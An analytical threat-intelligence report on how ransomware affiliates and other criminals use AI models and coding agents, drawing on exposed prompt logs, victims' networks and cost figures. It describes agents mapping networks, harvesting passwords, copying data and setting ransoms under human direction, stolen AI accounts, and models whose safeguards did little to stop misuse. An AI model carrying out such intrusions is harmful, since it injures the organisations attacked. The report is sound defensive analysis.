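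Even with these doubts, models very probably chose commands in real attacks within months of IBM's forecast. The cases don't follow IBM's sequence neatly. The most automated attack came in the same month as the simplest, and its operator had no known connection to any established ransomware group. Only the attack on the schools involved a known ransomware brand. Hive0163 doesn't appear in any of the four cases, so we can't tell from them whether a group that had tried AI-written malware went on to let a model run its intrusions.

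The firms also chose to publish these four cases because they had found signs of AI, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. None of the four investigations had the attackers' prompts to the model, though researchers did find records of that kind on servers linked to the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware operations.

### Familiar techniques

Symantec found no new techniques in the scripts used against the retailer. Baciu found nothing new in the toolkit the 3AM affiliate used against the schools, mostly programs supplied with Windows, and Clark wrote that none of JADEPUFFER's individual techniques was new or sophisticated. IBM's word "unspectacular" would fit the tools and techniques in all three cases. Yet the intruders at the retailer reached at least six more servers, the 3AM affiliate moved from one school to others, and JADEPUFFER wiped out production data.

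The quality of the code is therefore a poor guide to danger. These attacks depended on whether a person or program could combine ordinary steps and recover when one failed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which draws on Anthropic's own investigations of how attackers use AI, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of risk.

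None of this makes Slopoly more dangerous than it looked, but it means a test of IBM's broader claim should measure what intruders achieve rather than examine their code. A useful test would compare how far similar intruders get with and without a model, and the retailer's case is too muddled to allow that comparison.

Because the techniques are familiar, existing defenses can also work against them. Security software stopped the loaders at the retailer. Baciu points out that new trusts between directories are rare, so an alert for them adds little work. JADEPUFFER depended on an unpatched server, default passwords and a database open to the internet.

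Defenders may have less time to respond, but claims about how much less require caution. In IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, said that the window between the first warning and serious damage was now "measured in seconds, not hours". He was referring to a period of 31 seconds, which covers one correction. Before it encrypted anything, JADEPUFFER spent about eight minutes checking whether it could break out of the database server, which could be enough time for an automatic block to work.

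## What ransomware affiliates' own AI logs show

A coding agent usually saves its conversations as files on the machine where it runs. If a criminal runs one on a rented server and leaves that server open to the internet, anyone who finds it can read what the criminal asked for, what the model did and what went wrong. Investigators with these logs have to infer much less than IBM and the firms that investigated the later intrusions, which had to work out a model's role from code, commands and timings.

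### What Talos found in prompt logs

In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research team, published a study of prompt logs from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Axios, which interviewed Nick Biasini of Talos, reports in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that hackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. Talos doesn't say how many logs it has or how many people wrote them. It claims that criminal use of AI is "exploding", which may be right, but the logs can't show growth because their number is unknown and there is no earlier collection to compare them with.

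Talos sorted the uses of AI into three kinds: writing malicious software, running scams and similar operations on a larger scale, and looking for security flaws. Talos often couldn't tell whether the people looking for flaws were criminals or researchers hoping for the rewards that companies pay for reporting them. None of the cases involves ransomware, so the study is relevant to IBM's claim mainly for its evidence on who benefits from AI.

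Talos concluded that what a model could add depended largely on the skill people already had. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, wanted a tool that would use them to flood websites with traffic. The model produced a basic version, but the novice didn't understand the code and struggled to improve it. At the other extreme, the operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus ran attacks from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action, and broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

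This finding is partly circular, because Talos judged people's skill from the same logs and code it used to judge their results. Someone whose project fails will look less skilled. But the novice's questions about how the program functioned are evidence of inexperience whatever the outcome.

The case most relevant to ransomware involves an operator who understood bulk email well but programming poorly. The operator knew how email providers judge senders and limit suspicious traffic, but had the model build nearly all of the system, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it". The resulting system had many faults. Its messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period covered by the logs, and the model spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing problems caused by its own earlier changes. Talos still judged that AI had significantly expanded what the operator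 could do.

A ransomware affiliate who can run an intrusion but can't program is in much the same position. The case therefore supports the earlier guess that such affiliates have a lot to gain. It also suggests that development times measured up to the first working version, as with VoidLink, can understate the work involved, because they leave out later repairs.

Another case offers evidence on whether a model wrote Slopoly. A French-speaking operator used AI to turn public research on a web software flaw, React2Shell, into a system for collecting passwords and source code. The operator had a list of 9,180 machines and collected data from 54 targets. In this case, the operator's written instructions to the model survive. Talos found inaccurate labels in the code and features that didn't work as advertised, which resemble Slopoly's exaggerated description of itself as polymorphic. This suggests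 IBM was right to treat that description as a clue to AI authorship, although one example doesn't make exaggeration a reliable sign of it.

People can easily overestimate a model's role in a crime, even when they have the logs. Talos recovered many AI conversations from the server of someone who was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, but none of them connected the model to the creation or use of the mining tools.

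Talos also found that the models' safeguards gave little protection.

### The servers linked to INC and The Gentlemen

In October, researchers published records from people who carry out ransomware attacks. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes what the security firm calls an AI-driven intrusion ecosystem, run by affiliates of those two groups. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the firm found seven exposed servers holding AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of an encryptor.

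The central figure was a Russian-speaking operator who broke into networks, stole data for extortion and supplied infrastructure to other criminals. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that one open directory contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. SOCRadar estimates that the operators targeted 62 organisations.

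They worked through a framework called Phantom, which they ran with commercial models and the coding agent OpenCode. For each victim, a person wrote a prompt and then reviewed every step, while the agent carried out the intrusion. SOCRadar calls this "AI-executed, human-approved". Symantec and Bitdefender had to estimate the human share of the work in their September cases from pauses between commands, but these logs record it directly.

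The attacks followed a familiar course. The operators got in through flaws in remote access products and similar systems at the edge of a network. Then they mapped the network, tried to gain domain administrator rights, collected passwords, and copied files, starting with those from finance, personnel, legal and executive departments. According to SOCRadar, reused passwords did the most to extend the operators' reach. In one case, a single password gave access to the victim's VPN, servers, backups and security management system.

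The operators' own records show mixed results from their attempts to get past the security software on companies' machines. These records are more believable than most statements by criminals because the operators weren't writing for an audience. The figure of 62 is an estimate of organisations targeted, and given these mixed results, some of those attacks may have failed.

Human approval also limits how much time an agent can save. Someone who has to read each step before the next one runs is busy throughout the intrusion, even if the model does the typing and much of the reasoning.

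Another affiliate of The Gentlemen seems to have supervised the AI less closely. *$4 на компанию. Вымогатели нашли способ масштабировать взлом с помощью ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of research by the news site Cybernews, describes an open server that Cybernews researchers found on 22 July. The server held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies. Its tools differ from those on the servers SOCRadar described, so this affiliate was probably a different person.

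This affiliate gave stolen logins for GitLab, a platform where companies keep their source code, to an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. The agent explored each victim's systems, looked for passwords and security flaws, moved further into the network and copied out what it found. It could run several attacks at once. It also estimated the stolen files' value and calculated a ransom. The affiliate no longer encrypted victims' files and relied on threatening to publish them.

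The files included 86 Python scripts that the model had written, with victims' real addresses in them. These scripts show that at least one affiliate routinely had an agent write code for particular victims. IBM's prediction of ephemeral malware fits them better than it fits Slopoly, which probably came from a builder designed to make many copies.

Antipov concludes that ransomware crews are becoming limited more by access to networks than by how many skilled people they have to work through them. If so, agents ease a shortage of skilled people that writing backdoors faster would barely reduce, since building tools was only a small part of the work in the earlier worked example. The evidence from the server can't prove this, because nobody knows how many companies the same affiliate could have handled without an agent, or how many of the 30 paid.

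### A commercial coding agent in Aurora's attacks

Aurora is a newer ransomware group that security firms first described in May 2026. Two of those firms, CloudSEK and Gambit Security, separately studied its exposed servers. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the group's operators used Cursor, an ordinary commercial coding agent, for hands-on work against ten targets after someone had given the agent credentials or another route into the network.

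CloudSEK found activity against more than 20 organisations in nine countries between April and July. Aurora has since named four of the organisations on its leak site. The recovered chats, in Russian, contain plans for several stages of an attack, including a full plan for exploiting the certificate system of a Windows network.

The Windows and Linux versions of Aurora's encryptor came from a single codebase, and The Hacker News doesn't report any sign that a model wrote it. Slopoly, by contrast, is a script that a model probably wrote, but people seem to have run the attack that used it themselves. Hive0163 was very likely not the heavier user of AI, although someone who examined only the two groups' malware would have concluded that it was.

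### The case that leading groups hold back

In November, BushidoToken, a threat intelligence blogger who tracks ransomware campaigns daily, argued that cases like these are misleading. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026), the blogger observed that smaller and newer groups were trying autonomous attack tools, while affiliates of leading operations such as Akira, Qilin and Rhysida were "conspicuously absent". BushidoToken thinks avoiding these tools is a sensible business decision.

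One is cost, because agents reread and retry as they work and so use many tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. The table lists the costs that BushidoToken and Antipov report.

| User | Work described | Reported model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliate of INC and The Gentlemen, using Phantom | An estimated 62 organisations targeted | $23,900 |
| n0n, a newer extortion group | Help with its operations | More than $7,000 |
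| Affiliate of INC and the related Lynx, using CyberStrikeAI | Attacks on FortiGate devices and the networks behind them | $4,500 |
| Affiliate of The Gentlemen, using a DeepSeek model | Data theft from more than 30 companies | About $0.40 to $4 per company |

Even the largest of these bills, $23,900, is only about 6% of the median ransom payment that Coveware reported for the third quarter. If the bill covers all 62 organisations, it comes to about $385 each, roughly a seventh of what an affiliate might pay a broker for access to one network. The affiliate in the last row spent perhaps a hundredth as much per company, but that figure leaves out servers and stolen logins, and the Phantom bill may include failed attacks or work on the framework itself.

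Cost alone is unlikely to put off a successful affiliate, and some criminals don't pay for the models. Cisco Talos saw signs of stolen company AI accounts in its logs. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes the wider trade in stolen keys, which lets criminals run models at someone else's expense. Antipov (2026) reports one case, in the Russian-language article *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60*, in which resellers charged $60 for unlimited use while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million.

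A commercial AI provider can log an affiliate's requests and help the police identify the account's owner. Running a model on private hardware avoids this, but BushidoToken points out that export controls make the necessary chips expensive and hard to get for Russian-speaking groups. Keeping such records anywhere is still risky, since SOCRadar could read about victims, stolen passwords and methods in one place on the exposed servers. But these operators had left their own servers open, and a more careful affiliate could avoid that mistake while still using a commercial model.

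BushidoToken also argues that current attack frameworks are poorly matched to what leading affiliates need. The frameworks are best at finding a way into a network from outside, but these affiliates buy access from brokers. Once inside, they need help moving quickly through Windows networks and encrypting the machines that host a company's virtual servers.

Evidence from the exposed servers counts against this argument. Aurora's operators and the affiliate who attacked GitLab systems both brought in an agent once they had credentials, so they used it for work that a buyer of access still has to do. BushidoToken also mentions reports that the INC/Lynx affiliate used CyberStrikeAI on Windows directories and virtual servers. The argument may still hold for ARTEX, the framework the blogger discusses most, but not for agents in general.

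The best reason for established affiliates not to rely on AI agents is that they already have methods that work. They attack large companies with security staff on duty around the clock, and one clumsy command from an agent can cost them access to the network and a seven-figure payment. The mixed results in the Phantom operators' records suggest that this worry is justified. Affiliates who mostly attack small companies risk less by experimenting with agents.

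BushidoToken thinks leading affiliates probably do use AI, but where others can't see it. A model running on their own machines could write scripts, disguise code, draft phishing messages or sort stolen documents, and leave little or no trace. This is plausible, but the lack of visible evidence can't confirm it, because there would also be none if affiliates didn't use AI.

The blogger's list of known cases among established groups is also incomplete. It has two entries, one for INC/Lynx and one for INC and The Gentlemen, but omits the GitLab affiliate, whose server Cybernews had described more than two months earlier. Evidence of other cases comes from victims' networks. Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026) describes an attack in which the firm's investigators concluded that a Claude agent had carried out a significant part on its own, under the criminal's control.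 Baciu's 3AM case is another, though 3AM doesn't have the standing of Akira or Qilin.

### Evidence from careless criminals

Every log in these studies comes from someone who failed to protect it, so the studies can greatly overrepresent careless criminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 careful criminals and 20 careless ones use AI, and that 1% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones expose their logs. Researchers would then find four careless users and one careful one, even though careful users outnumber careless ones five to one.

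If careless criminals also tend to be less skilled, their logs will make AI look less useful to criminals than it is. That could apply to Talos's study, where expert users got by far the most from the models. But carelessness and low skill aren't closely linked. Interlock, which had exploited an undisclosed Cisco flaw for weeks, left its whole toolkit on an exposed server.

Logs also capture some uses of AI better than others. An agent that runs an intrusion produces thousands of messages on a server that researchers may come across, while someone who asks a chatbot for one backdoor and pastes the answer into a file leaves almost nothing there. Researchers who rely on exposed servers are therefore most likely to miss the kind of use IBM suspected in Slopoly.

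No one can calculate from exposed logs what share of criminals use AI, because criminals who don't use it have no such logs. Reports based on victims' networks, such as Northwave's, miss the use of AI by attackers who clean up a model's output, but they don't depend on attackers leaving a server unsecured. Both kinds of evidence include ransomware attacks in which an AI agent did much of the work, so carelessness can't fully explain why such cases appear.

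### Whether Hive0163 is typical

The Gentlemen ranks second in the victim counts, so it is one of the "high-profile cybercrime groups" that IBM's claim was about. Krebs (2026), in *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’*, reported in June that the group offered affiliates 90% of each ransom. BushidoToken calls the group long-running, although it began only in mid-2025. Many of its members had experience from before then, since the high share attracted affiliates from rival groups.

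Other evidence comes from the group's internal chats, which leaked in May. Check Point Research obtained part of the material after someone posted it on a criminal forum. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analysed 3,366 messages, which cover 66 confirmed victims and include signs of AI-assisted operations.

In these chats the administrator, who uses the name zeta88, claimed to have "vibe-coded" a control panel in three days, according to the security firm KELA. The output needed correcting by hand, and members also discussed programming with models that lack safeguards. This is close to what BushidoToken thinks leading criminals do out of sight. The chats are also better evidence than Slopoly for IBM's claim about speed, because they include a time given by the person who did the work. But there is nothing to compare the three days with, and the administrator may have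 been boasting.

The group's name also appears in an intrusion that closely resembles the Slopoly case. In April, investigators at The DFIR Report, which publishes detailed accounts of attacks, watched intruders get in with a backdoor called EtherRAT. They later added a new malware framework called TukTuk and a commercial remote support program, stole data, and then deployed The Gentlemen's ransomware. Another researcher had analysed TukTuk and judged it to be AI-generated, which is the same kind of evidence IBM had for Slopoly. In both attacks, the intruders already had another way to control the network when they brought in the probably AI-written program.

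The Gentlemen therefore comes closer than any other group to the sequence that IBM predicted, with AI-written tools in the spring and an agent running intrusions by July. But the people behind the two steps share a group name and may never have worked together. Treating one affiliate's use of an agent as the whole group's practice would repeat the mistake in the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper. The records show that people working with prominent groups use AI, in some cases heavily, but not that most of them do.

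Hive0163 probably used a model to write a modest script to add to tools that already worked, which looks fairly typical. Leaving the model's comments in place may be less typical, since an experienced affiliate who wanted to hide the use of AI would have removed them. The group's structure also differs, because it deploys its own encryptor, while most of the people in these records are affiliates.

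BushidoToken names Rhysida, the operation from which Interlock may have grown, as one of three absent from the trend. That absence concerns autonomous attack tools, so it is compatible with Slopoly. The known facts about Hive0163 fit the same pattern. Amazon's account of the group's exposed server doesn't mention AI, but the server was for delivering malware. Any prompts would more likely be on the members' own machines, which nobody has reported finding.
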